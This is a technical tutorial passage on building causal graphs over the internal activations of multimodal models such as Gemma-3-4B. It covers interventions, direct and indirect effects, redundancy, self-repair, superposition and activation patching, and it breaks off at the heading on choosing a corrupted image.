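# Building causal graphs over the internal representations of large multimodal models

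## Causal graphs and the inside of a multimodal model

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows between them, where an arrow from A to B means that changing A changes B. Epidemiologists draw such graphs for drugs and side effects. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, draw them for the quantities a network computes between input and output. In a large multimodal model, which processes text together with images or other inputs, a graph might run from part of a photograph, through a few internal quantities, to the word the model produces.

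People want these graphs to explain a model's errors and remove its hallucinations, such as the six-fingered hand examined in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). They also want them for auditing, because ordinary tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

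### From a photograph to an answer

Most multimodal models that answer questions about images share one design. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, connected to a language model by a small bridge module. Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google DeepMind, is a convenient example, partly because Yang and colleagues later traced circuits in it.

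Suppose a user gives Gemma-3-4B a photograph of a table and asks whether there is a cup in it. Software resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder, a 417-million-parameter version of SigLIP, divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. To save computation, the model then averages neighbouring vectors until a 16 by 16 grid is left. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the last step, a linear projection (multiplication by one learned matrix) that converts each of the 256 averages to the width of the language model, 2,560 numbers. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. Each nominally corresponds to a block of 56 by 56 pixels, but the encoder has already mixed information across the picture, so an image token from the corner can carry information about the middle.

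The question enters the model as text tokens, each a word or piece of a word with its own vector of 2,560 numbers. The image and text tokens form one sequence of perhaps 270 vectors, which passes through the language model's 34 layers. A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. The hidden states for the image tokens alone contain 655,360 numbers after each layer, or about 22 million across all 34.

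A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head multiplies the hidden states by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector for every position. It then compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $t'$:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

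Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to sum the value vectors, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at $t$. The configuration in *Gemma3 4B*, from the Gemma documentation, lists 8 heads per layer. Yang and colleagues give 34, probably by mistake, since that is the number of layers.

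A text token takes information only from itself and earlier positions, while image tokens exchange information in both directions, which Google's *Gemma explained* describes as an exception for image inputs only. If the image comes before the question, a causal graph therefore cannot have an arrow from the question to the image tokens. Their hidden states are the same in all 34 layers whatever the user asks, so the model can adapt its answer to the question only at the text positions. Most layers also limit how far apart connected tokens can be. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that five of every six layers are local, with a span of 1,024 tokens, and the sixth is global. One image and a short question fit inside that span, so the limit matters only for longer inputs.

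The MLP works on one position at a time. In its textbook form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ expands the 2,560 numbers to 10,240, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each of these separately, and $W_2$ brings the result back to 2,560. The 10,240 intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons.

Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Both add to it, so the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write it out as

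$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

with $h_0$ for the vectors that enter the first layer and $h'_k$ for the sum after the attention step of layer $k$. Because whatever layer 3 adds is still a term in the sum at layer 30, an arrow can run from one to the other directly and skip everything between. It can also run through any of the layers between, which take the same term as input and add something in response. The formula leaves out normalisation, the steps that rescale vectors inside each layer. For a fixed input this is a fair simplification, but an intervention that changes a vector also changes the factor by which the model rescales it.

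After layer 34, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score, or logit, for each of about 262,000 possible next tokens. The answer to the cup question depends mostly on the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

### Variables, interventions and effects

A structural causal model makes the idea of an arrow exact. It consists of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each: a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the arrows from the mechanisms. Write $f_X(y, \mathbf{z})$ for the value that the mechanism of $X$ returns when $Y$ equals $y$ and the remaining variables have the values $\mathbf{z}$. An arrow runs from $Y$ to $X$, which makes $Y$ a parent of $X$, if for at least one choice of $\mathbf{z}$ some pair of values $y_1$ and $y_2$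 gives different results:

$$f_X(y_1, \mathbf{z}) \neq f_X(y_2, \mathbf{z})$$

In words, changing $Y$ alone changes $X$ in at least one situation. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The notation $do(Z=z)$ means setting $Z$ to $z$ in this way. In a network, this means pausing the run at some layer, overwriting a value, and running the remaining layers from there.

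Take three variables. $X$ is 1 if the photograph contains a cup and 0 if it does not. $Z$ is a number in a middle layer that responds to cups, and $Y$ is the logit of "yes" minus that of "no". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the mechanisms are

$$Z = 2X, \qquad Y = X + 3Z + 2XZ$$

$X$ reaches $Y$ both directly and through $Z$. Two values of $X$ and two of $Z$ give four possible runs.

| Photograph | Value of $Z$ | $Y$ |
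|---|---|---|
| No cup ($X=0$) | 0, its natural value | 0 |
| Cup ($X=1$) | 2, its natural value | 11 |
| Cup ($X=1$) | 0, by intervention | 1 |
| No cup ($X=0$) | 2, by intervention | 6 |

The total effect of the cup is 11, the difference between the two natural runs. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the natural direct effect as the change in $Y$ when $X$ changes but $Z$ keeps the value it had before. This effect is 1 here. The natural indirect effect is the change in $Y$ when $X$ stays the same but $Z$ takes the value it would have had if $X$ had changed. This effect is 6 here. The two add up to 7, and the missing 4 comes from the term $2XZ$, which contributes only when the cup and the activation are both present. Without that term the mechanisms would be linear, and Pearl shows that in linear models the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect.

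There is a further wrinkle, and it affects how one should interpret published numbers. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, define the indirect effect by starting from the model's normal run and overwriting $Z$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

where $m$ is the output measure, $z_1$ the natural value and $z_2$ the replacement. With the cup photograph as the normal run, this gives 11 − 1 = 10. Pearl's version, which starts from the photograph without a cup, gives 6. Neither is a mistake. The first measures how much the answer loses when $Z$ goes missing, the second how much $Z$ can supply by itself, and in a nonlinear network there is no reason for them to agree.

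Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter holds $Z$ at a chosen value. The cup's controlled direct effect is 1 at $Z=0$ and 5 at $Z=2$. Pearl's example is a drug that works only alongside aspirin, given to a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated, but its controlled direct effect is nonzero when aspirin is held at a nonzero dose.

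Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because researchers would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. They can make the equivalent comparison in a network by rerunning it on the same photograph.

### Correlation between activations

Very different networks can produce identical recordings of activations, so two activations rising and falling together is not enough evidence to draw an arrow between them. It is tempting to draw one anyway because recording activations takes much less work than intervening on them.

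Suppose an early quantity $C$ is 1 for photographs with a cup and 0 otherwise, and two later activations $A$ and $B$ both depend on it, with $A = 3C$ and $B = 2C$. Then $A$ and $B$ are perfectly correlated over any collection of photographs with and without cups. Now suppose that in a second network $A$ is still $3C$, but $B$ depends on $A$ instead, with $B = \tfrac{2}{3}A$. Both networks produce the same pair of values for every photograph, 3 and 2 with a cup and 0 and 0 without, so recording these values cannot distinguish the networks. Setting $A$ to 0 on a photograph with a cup does distinguish them, because $B$ stays at 2 in the first network and falls to 0 in the second. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from $A$ to $B$ only for the second network.

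$C$ is a confounder, a common cause of both. We should expect confounders everywhere inside a transformer, because all the components in a layer take the same residual stream as input. It is also possible to make the opposite error and miss a real effect. Pearl mentions a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis directly while also preventing it indirectly, by preventing pregnancies. If the two paths canceled, the pill and the disease would show no association even though both effects were real.

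Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Pearl's causal ladder to sort claims by the evidence they need. The bottom rung is association, such as an activation predicting that the model will refuse a request. The next is intervention, such as overwriting the activation and changing how often the model refuses. The top rung is for counterfactual claims about a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt it complied with. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often make claims on a higher rung than their evidence supports, and that even a successful intervention establishes an effect only for the edits and prompts tested.

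### The exact graph and the readable one

The program that runs Gemma-3-4B is a perfect causal graph of the model, and researchers already have it because the weights are public. Each number the program computes is a variable, and the line of code that computes it is its mechanism. Mueller and colleagues call this computation graph the full causal graph of the network, and Geiger and colleagues grant that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about such a model. Researchers can predict the result of any intervention without error by running the model with that intervention applied.

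The graph is also useless for explaining why the model reported a cup. A typical node is coordinate 1,407 of the hidden state at the 83rd image token after layer 12, and its mechanism is a sum over thousands of other numbers that are no more meaningful than it is.

The task is therefore to find a second, much smaller graph whose nodes a reader can interpret and which still predicts the effects of interventions on the model. For the cup question, it might have four nodes: the objects in the picture, the object the question asks about, whether the two match, and the answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as a low-level causal model and the readable algorithm as a high-level hypothesis about it. To test the hypothesis, a researcher has to specify where the network represents each high-level variable, overwrite it there, and compare the model's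 answer with the small graph's prediction. Removing "cup" from the variable for the objects in the picture should change the answer from "yes" to "no". If the question was about a dog, the same edit should not change the answer, and this prediction can also fail.

Geiger and colleagues compare the problem to studying weather or an economy, where many small variables can be understood only through larger ones such as pressure or inflation. Neural networks are easier to study in one respect, because an experimenter can measure and set every small variable exactly. For large models, nobody expects the graph's larger variables to match the network's small ones perfectly, and the practical aim is a graph that is approximately right. A graph's fidelity describes how closely it matches the model and on which interventions. The model's size, its nonlinearity and variation between inputs all make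 high fidelity hard to achieve.

Researchers often call the smaller graph a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the computation graph, with components or representational units as nodes and information flow as edges. A small circuit can still be hard to interpret if its nodes are attention heads whose function nobody knows.

### What every method has to choose

Any method for building such a graph has to settle what counts as a node, how to measure an edge, and over which inputs.

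Candidates for nodes range from coarse to fine. The language model in Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, 272 attention heads and 348,160 MLP neurons, and each neuron has a separate value at every position. Heads and neurons are already defined by the architecture, so a program can step through them one by one. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so there is little reason to expect one coordinate to represent cups. Many researchers therefore use directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates, or subspaces made of several directions. These tend to be easier to interpret, but Mueller and colleagues note that the network does not come with a list of them, so finding them requires an additional tool, such as a trained classifier or a learned dictionary. Any errors in that tool carry over into the graph.

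The formal definition of a parent admits too many edges to be of much use. The weight matrices connect nearly everything to nearly everything downstream, so almost every permitted arrow has some effect under some setting. Methods therefore measure the size of each effect and drop the edges with small ones. That requires an output measure, a cutoff, a decision about what to hold fixed, and a replacement value for the overwritten node. Mueller and colleagues list the usual sources of replacement values: the value from another input with the opposite answer, an average over many inputs, or zero. The choice changes which effect is measured. In the example above, a photograph without a cup really does produce $Z = 0$, but for most activations zero has no such meaning and may be a value that no photograph produces.

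The inputs used to build a graph determine what it describes. Barez and colleagues describe one line of work that looks for the circuit behind a capability, which researchers define by a set of questions that exercise it, and another that traces a single answer to a single prompt. A graph built from one prompt may not hold for another, while a graph built from a set of questions is an average, which can mislead. If overwriting $Z$ lowers the score by 10 points on questions about cups and has no effect on questions about dogs, a set with equal numbers of each yields an edge of strength 5, which is wrong for every question in the set.

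## Why accurate graphs are hard to build

### Size

Suppose Gemma-3-4B receives the photograph of the table and a question of 20 tokens. The image adds 256 tokens, for a total of 276 positions, so the hidden states output by its 34 layers contain 34 × 276 × 2,560 numbers, or about 24 million. That is too many to test each one as a node. A much coarser graph, with one node for the attention block and one for the MLP at every position in every layer, would still have 18,768 nodes and up to 1.8 × 10⁸ pairs in which one node might affect the other.

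The architecture rules out direct arrows between just over half of these pairs, leaving about 80 million. Attention blocks in the same layer cannot affect each other, an MLP reads only its own position, and nothing flows back from the question to an image that precedes it. Overwriting one node in a single run reveals its total effect on everything after it, so measuring all the total effects takes 18,768 runs. Measuring how much each arrow contributes to the answer requires a separate run for every arrow, in which the experimenter changes only what the receiving node reads from the sending node. At an assumed 100 runs per second, that takes nine days for one prompt and 25 years for a thousand.

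For comparison, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) counts 32,491 possible edges in GPT-2 small, the 2019 language model on which researchers developed many of these methods. The count is low partly because each node covers all token positions. At the same speed, testing every edge would take about five minutes.

For a larger model, researchers have to merge nodes, skip most of them or estimate their effects. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that there is no generally accepted way to decide which neurons to study, and so no bound on the probability of picking the wrong ones. The typical error is leaving out something that matters. Even dropping only weak arrows can cause a large error, since a hundred thousand arrows that contribute 0.0001 logits each add up to 10 logits if their effects all have the same sign.

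Still, most arrows probably matter little for any particular question. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly from a clean photograph but incorrectly from a degraded copy. They ran the model on the degraded copy while restoring some image tokens to their clean values. In four models with a vision encoder, restoring 12 to 23 well-chosen tokens inside the encoder recovered half as many answers as restoring all of them. Randomly chosen tokens had to be four to fifteen times as numerous to do the same. Finding the small set requires ranking the tokens, and the best ranking method differed between models. The paper's main method beat the alternatives in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 but lost to a simpler one in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3.5.

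### Redundant causes

Even unlimited computing time would not make one-at-a-time tests sufficient. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the activations of two image tokens that each carry enough information to identify the cup, and let $y$ be 1 if the model reports a cup:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the input is −1, so $y = 1$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 raises the input to 0, which leaves $y$ at 1, and the same holds for $x_2$. Setting both to 0 raises the input to 1, and $y$ falls to 0. A researcher who removes one token at a time would draw no arrow from either token, so the graph would show no cause for the answer.

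Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates overdetermination with philosophers' example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same time. Either rock would have broken the bottle on its own, so removing one throw doesn't change the outcome. Mueller argues that interpretability methods miss such causes because they rely on the counterfactual definition of a cause. He also argues that missing even a few causes matters, because if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the methods will disproportionately miss the more redundant kinds.

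Testing combinations of nodes would solve the problem in principle, but the 18,768 nodes form 176 million pairs and over a trillion triples. Even triples may not be enough, because if four tokens each suffice to identify the cup, removing three of them changes nothing. It takes less computation to also test in the opposite direction, by starting from a photograph without a cup and inserting activations. The table compares the formula above, which behaves like a logical OR, with $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which behaves like an AND.

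| Inputs | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One 1, the other 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one input from the top row reveals the AND but misses the OR, and inserting one into the bottom row does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for circuit discovery in general, and that most existing methods use only removal. A method that deletes edges one at a time can end up keeping one edge of an OR, but which one depends on the search order.

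They measured the resulting instability in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received a drink. They ran one search method from 30 random starting points and kept about 1,000 edges each time. Circuits found by only removing activations differed from one another by about 90 more edges, on average, than circuits found by combining removal with insertion. The combined circuits were not noticeably more faithful, so the usual check of a circuit's faithfulness would not have revealed the missing edges.

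Image tokens are an obvious place to look for redundancy. *Script* (2025) reports that similarity between tokens is highest for neighbours, falls with distance, and rises again for tokens far apart. *ERASE* (Lee, Min and Kim, 2026) cut the image tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to a quarter and kept 95.70% of its accuracy. That figure overstates the redundancy, because the method also discards tokens that are irrelevant to the question rather than redundant. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) better separates redundancy from irrelevance. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, about 30% of the image tokens are nearly the same in every picture and appear to carry no information, and removing them raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it only to 50.1, even though those tokens do carry information about the picture.

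The language model also copies relevant information about the picture from image positions to text positions, so the information is duplicated. Bhutani and colleagues tracked this copying in seven models by restoring clean values in one layer at a time, either at all the image positions or at all the text positions after the image. In the earliest layer tested, restoring the image positions recovered 92–100% of the lost answers, while restoring the text positions recovered 1–3%. In the last layer tested, the image positions recovered 0–2% and the text positions 99–100%.

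In a band of layers between these extremes, either restoration recovers more than half of the answers. The band is 1.3 layers wide in LLaVA-1.5 and 4.4 in Gemma 4 12B. Within it, damaging every image position in a clean run leaves more than half of the answers intact, but restoring those positions in a damaged run also recovers more than half of the answers. An experimenter could therefore conclude that the image positions are dispensable or that they are decisive, depending on which test they ran.

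It is still unknown how common redundancy is among single heads or neurons in a large multimodal model. Mueller cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable share of it. The OR edges in GPT-2 small and the band in multimodal models have since made redundancy a more concrete concern, but GPT-2 small is a small model and the band concerns whole blocks of positions.

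### Compensation by later layers

Some redundancy appears only after part of a model is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model can cause another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches units off at random during training and would have been the obvious explanation for the compensation.

Suppose a component $A$ normally adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, and a later component $B$ adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - \tfrac{3}{4}A)$. In a normal run, $B$ contributes 0 and the total is 4. With $A$ ablated, $B$ contributes 3 and the total is 3. So $A$ has a direct effect of 4 but a total effect of 1, and a graph weighted by total effects understates $A$'s normal contribution by three quarters. Ablating $B$ in a normal run changes nothing, so $B$ doesn't appear in the graph.

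Mueller calls this preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. It is easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher who has found $A$ can ablate it and then look for $B$. Holding $B$ at its normal value while ablating $A$ also reveals the full effect of $A$. But doing this to every later component blocks ordinary indirect effects as well as the compensation.

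*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much later parts of a model compensate when individual attention heads are ablated. It tested Pythia-1B, an open research model, across a million tokens of its training data. The model partly compensated for many of the ablated heads, including heads in the last layer, where no later attention or MLP block remains. Only the final normalisation follows these heads, and it rescales the whole hidden state once a head's output is removed. So even a component with no backup can look weaker under ablation than it is. Because the repair is partial, some effect is still left to measure, and a low cutoff will catch components that a high one would miss.

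### Chains that do not carry through

Arrows from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$ do not guarantee that changing $A$ changes $C$, though a reader will naturally assume they do. In a counterexample that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would also have lived without it.

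The same structure is easy to build from a ReLU. Let $A$ be 1 if the boulder rolls, let $B = A$ stand for ducking, and let survival be

$$C = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(A - B)$$

With the boulder, $A = B = 1$ and $C = 1$. If the boulder rolls and we prevent the duck, $C = 0$, so the arrow from $B$ to $C$ is real. Without the boulder, $A = B = 0$ and $C$ is again 1. Both arrows in the chain pass their tests, but the total effect of $A$ on $C$ is zero.

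Mueller cites a condition under which, if $B$ depends on $A$ and $C$ depends on $B$, $C$ also depends on $A$. The condition is that $B$ lies on every path from $A$ to $C$ and $A$ can bring about every value of $B$. Single components of a transformer will rarely meet it, because the residual stream carries the contribution of $A$ past $B$ to later layers and many other components help determine $B$. The complete set of hidden states after a layer lies on every path, but a node containing all of them would be unreadable. Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow as a claim about only the two nodes it connects, and testing any claim about a longer path separately.

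A graph that keeps only the nodes whose ablation changes the output omits the steps by which the model builds its intermediate variables. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found a circuit for continuing numbered lists, with a unit in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. The unit had no incoming arrows, so the graph did not show how the model computes it. Mueller repeated the search with that unit's activation as the target instead of the output. He found units in the first layer that detect particular numbers, then units for lists of numbers, then units for increasing sequences. He also found units that respond to a citation format common in the sample, which may reflect the sample more than how the model counts. Including every local cause would soon make the graph too large to read.

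### Superposition

The obstacles so far would exist even if every node had a clear meaning. Usually it doesn't, and one proposed reason is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a cup. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write the hidden state as a sum

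$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its direction, and the number of features $d$ exceeds the number of dimensions. A space of 2,560 dimensions holds at most 2,560 mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features some directions must overlap. This can work because most features are absent from most inputs. A photograph seldom contains a cup, a giraffe and a snowplough.

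Overlap between feature directions creates spurious effects. Suppose the directions for cups and dogs have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, and a photograph contains only a dog, which has value 4 along the dog direction. The reading along the cup direction is 1.2, although there is no cup. Ablating the cup direction removes this component, which lowers the reading along the dog direction from 4 to 3.64. A graph built directly from this result would have a weak arrow from cups to the answer about dogs.

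Shi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a single dimension encodes two features. Let $h = f_1 - f_2$, where both values are nonnegative and usually zero. When only one feature is present, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$. As the features become rarer, the share of variance this leaves unexplained approaches zero, while any linear readout leaves at least half unexplained. A later nonlinear layer can therefore use the two features separately. A researcher who treats the dimension as one node merges two variables, and setting $h$ to zero removes whichever feature is present.

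A linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the representation's width grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. Nonlinear methods can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. An image with many objects is therefore harder for linear tools than a short sentence that activates few features.

It is hard to tell how much superposition a trained model contains, because nobody has a list of its true features. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues note that perpendicular feature directions also produce such neurons if the directions do not line up with the neurons.

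Overlap between directions is correlated with errors in multimodal models. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each of 36 combinations of colour and shape in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B, then showed the models pictures of 2 to 40 objects and asked whether a particular one was present. Accuracy fell as the most similar distractor's direction came closer to the target's, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. These correlations are across groups of trials, and such correlations tend to be stronger than those across single trials. The result fits interference between crowded directions, but a red square and a red circle have overlapping directions partly because both are red, so it would also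 appear if the models simply confused objects that look alike.

### Curved representations

The sum above assumes that each feature has one direction and varies only in strength, but some features do not fit this. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and do the same with the months.

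If the days of the week lie on a circle, with Monday at angle 0 and each following day a seventh of a turn further on, representing them takes two coordinates, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. A node for the first coordinate alone has the value 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't distinguish them. Replacing both coordinates with their averages over the week gives the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no day, so this kind of ablation tests the model in a state it never normally enters.

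Arrows between single coordinates go wrong as well. Moving forward by an angle $\phi$ changes the first coordinate to

$$\cos(\theta + \phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$

The arrow from the old first coordinate to the new one has strength $\cos\phi$, which is 0.62 for "one day later" and −0.22 for "two days later", so no fixed strength is right for both questions. This matters in practice because the same paper shows that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to do this kind of arithmetic.

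*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines a character-count feature that a language model uses to decide where to break a line. The count lies along a rippled curve in a low-dimensional space, and many attention heads each produce part of the curvature. A graph with one node per head would split this one variable across many nodes, and ablating a single head would distort the curve that represents the count without removing it.

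Vision models contain similar structures. Savietto and colleagues estimated directions for 100 hues around the colour wheel and found a closed loop in all three of their models. The loop is uneven, with hues that people call green bunched together. As hues get further apart, their directions become less similar up to a point and then more similar again, so two quite different colours can overlap more than two moderately different ones. The geometry was nearly the same across models, with correlations of at least 0.93. The interventions swapped six named colours but did not move colours gradually along the loop, so the causal evidence is less complete than for the weekdays.

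A learned dictionary can still split one variable across many units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examined how a vision model represents the orientation of curved lines. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions of which only a few are active on any input, used a separate unit for each slice of the circle. A graph built from those units would have many nodes for orientation, with arrows that switch on and off as the line turns. A dictionary whose entries were 16-dimensional blocks captured all orientations in one block. Three wave patterns, with one, two and three cycles per turn, accounted for 89% of the variance in that block, so the shape was more complicated than a circle.

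Davies and Khakzar argue that nonlinear representations are especially likely in early and middle layers, because only the final layer has to arrange information so that a linear readout can use it. Researchers can look for these representations with more flexible tools, but a flexible enough tool can find a property that the model doesn't use.

### Dependence on the input

Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$. On a prompt where $x$ is 3, lowering it to 2 halves the output. On a prompt where $x$ is 0.5, lowering it further does nothing. The graph therefore has an arrow from $x$ to the output for the first prompt but not the second, even though the model's learned weights are the same. The abrupt change in slope at $x = 1$ also makes gradients unreliable guides to the effects of large changes. Attention varies even more, because the model computes the attention weights $A_{t,t'}$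 afresh for every prompt.

Objects change position from one image to another, a difficulty that text templates mostly avoid. If a cup moves from the left of a table to the right, it moves from one set of image tokens to another. When a graph uses numbered image tokens as nodes and is averaged over many photographs, the cup's effect is divided among all the positions where cups occur, and each node shows only a small part of it.

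A language model's circuit can depend strongly on the input even when the task stays the same. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) scored every edge of GPT-2 small separately on each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement and found that the important edges differed by sentence template. This contradicts the common assumption that averaging over enough prompts reveals a single circuit for the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar result in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B for the task of working out who received the drink.

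Some of this variation may come from the search rather than the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* varied several search settings at once on a number-comparison task in GPT-2 small. Across the 330 resulting circuits, 464 edges appeared in at least one, but only 7 appeared in more than 80%. Redundancy would produce this pattern even if the model always used the same mechanism, because when either of two edges is enough, a search can keep either one. Different lists of edges are therefore weaker evidence of different mechanisms than they seem.

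The handover from image to text positions provides a check that does not depend on selecting edges. In six of the seven models that Bhutani and colleagues tested, the layer at which restoring the image stopped working differed by at most 1.46 layers between two sets of questions. In Gemma 4 12B, that layer was about 26 for one set and 22 for the other, so an average over both would not describe either set accurately.

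Yang and colleagues avoid averaging by building a separate graph for each prompt, with the attention weights and the set of active units fixed as they are on that prompt. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph cannot predict what happens when an intervention changes them.

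## Measuring effects by replacing activations

The most direct way to test whether an activation matters is to copy it from one run of the model into another and see how the answer changes. Researchers call this activation patching or causal tracing. It needs no assumption about how the model represents information, because the experimenter measures the model itself. But the result depends heavily on the input used for the second run, and for images there is no obvious choice.

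### Three runs

In the earlier example, the model is asked whether there is a cup in a photograph of a table. In the clean run, the model receives the original photograph and gives "yes" a probability of, say, 0.90, while the program stores the activations. In the corrupted run, the model receives an altered photograph in which the cup is hard to make out, and the probability falls to 0.30. In the patched run, the model receives the altered photograph again, but the program replaces one activation, such as the output of the attention block in layer 15 at the last position, with the one stored from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mix of clean and corrupted activations, and the probability might rise to 0.75.

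Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, call the normalised effect the recovery rate:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The recovery rate here is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. It can fall below 0 if the patch lowers the probability further, and it is unstable when the corruption is weak. If the altered photograph lowered the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, a patch that raised it by 0.01 would have a recovery rate of 0.5.

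The model computes its logits from the hidden state at the last position after the last layer, so restoring that hidden state always gives a recovery rate of 1. Large effects at the last position in the final layers are therefore expected and not very informative.

The direction of copying also matters, which is why $Z$ in the earlier cup example had an effect of 6 in one direction and 10 in the other. The patching studies below all restore clean activations, so they can miss components that are necessary but have no effect when restored alone.

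### One edge or one route

Patching a component changes the input of everything downstream of it, so the result is a total effect and not the strength of any one arrow. Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set out for language models in 2023, measures a single arrow. Let $A$ be the sending component and $B$ the receiving one. Because the residual stream is a sum, the program can exchange just the term that $A$ contributed:

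$$\tilde{h} = h^{\text{corrupted}} - a^{\text{corrupted}} + a^{\text{clean}}$$

where $h$ is the vector that $B$ takes as input and $a$ is the output of $A$. The program computes the output of $B$ from $\tilde{h}$, inserts it into a corrupted run, and lets the later layers respond. All the components between $A$ and $B$ keep their corrupted values, so $A$ cannot influence $B$ by a detour.

If $B$ is an attention head, the experimenter can use $\tilde{h}$ only for the query, the key or the value. Changing the query or key shows whether $A$ affects where the head attends, and changing the value shows whether $A$ affects what the head copies.

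Interactions like the term $2XZ$ in the cup example can make the sum of a node's arrow strengths differ from its total effect.

Attention knockout is cruder and needs no second image. It stops every position in a target group from attending to any position in a source group. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) adapted it from work by Geva and colleagues on text-only models. For each target position $t$ and source position $t'$, the program sets the attention score between them to $-\infty$ before the softmax. The exponential of $-\infty$ is zero, so $t$ receives nothing from $t'$ in that layer.

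Knockout increases the remaining attention weights, because they still have to sum to one. If the last position gives weight 0.5 to the image, 0.3 to the question and 0.2 to itself, blocking the image raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The measured change in the answer therefore includes the effect of doubling these weights as well as the effect of removing the image. Knockout also only removes information, so it can miss routes that duplicate one another.

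### Choosing a corrupted image

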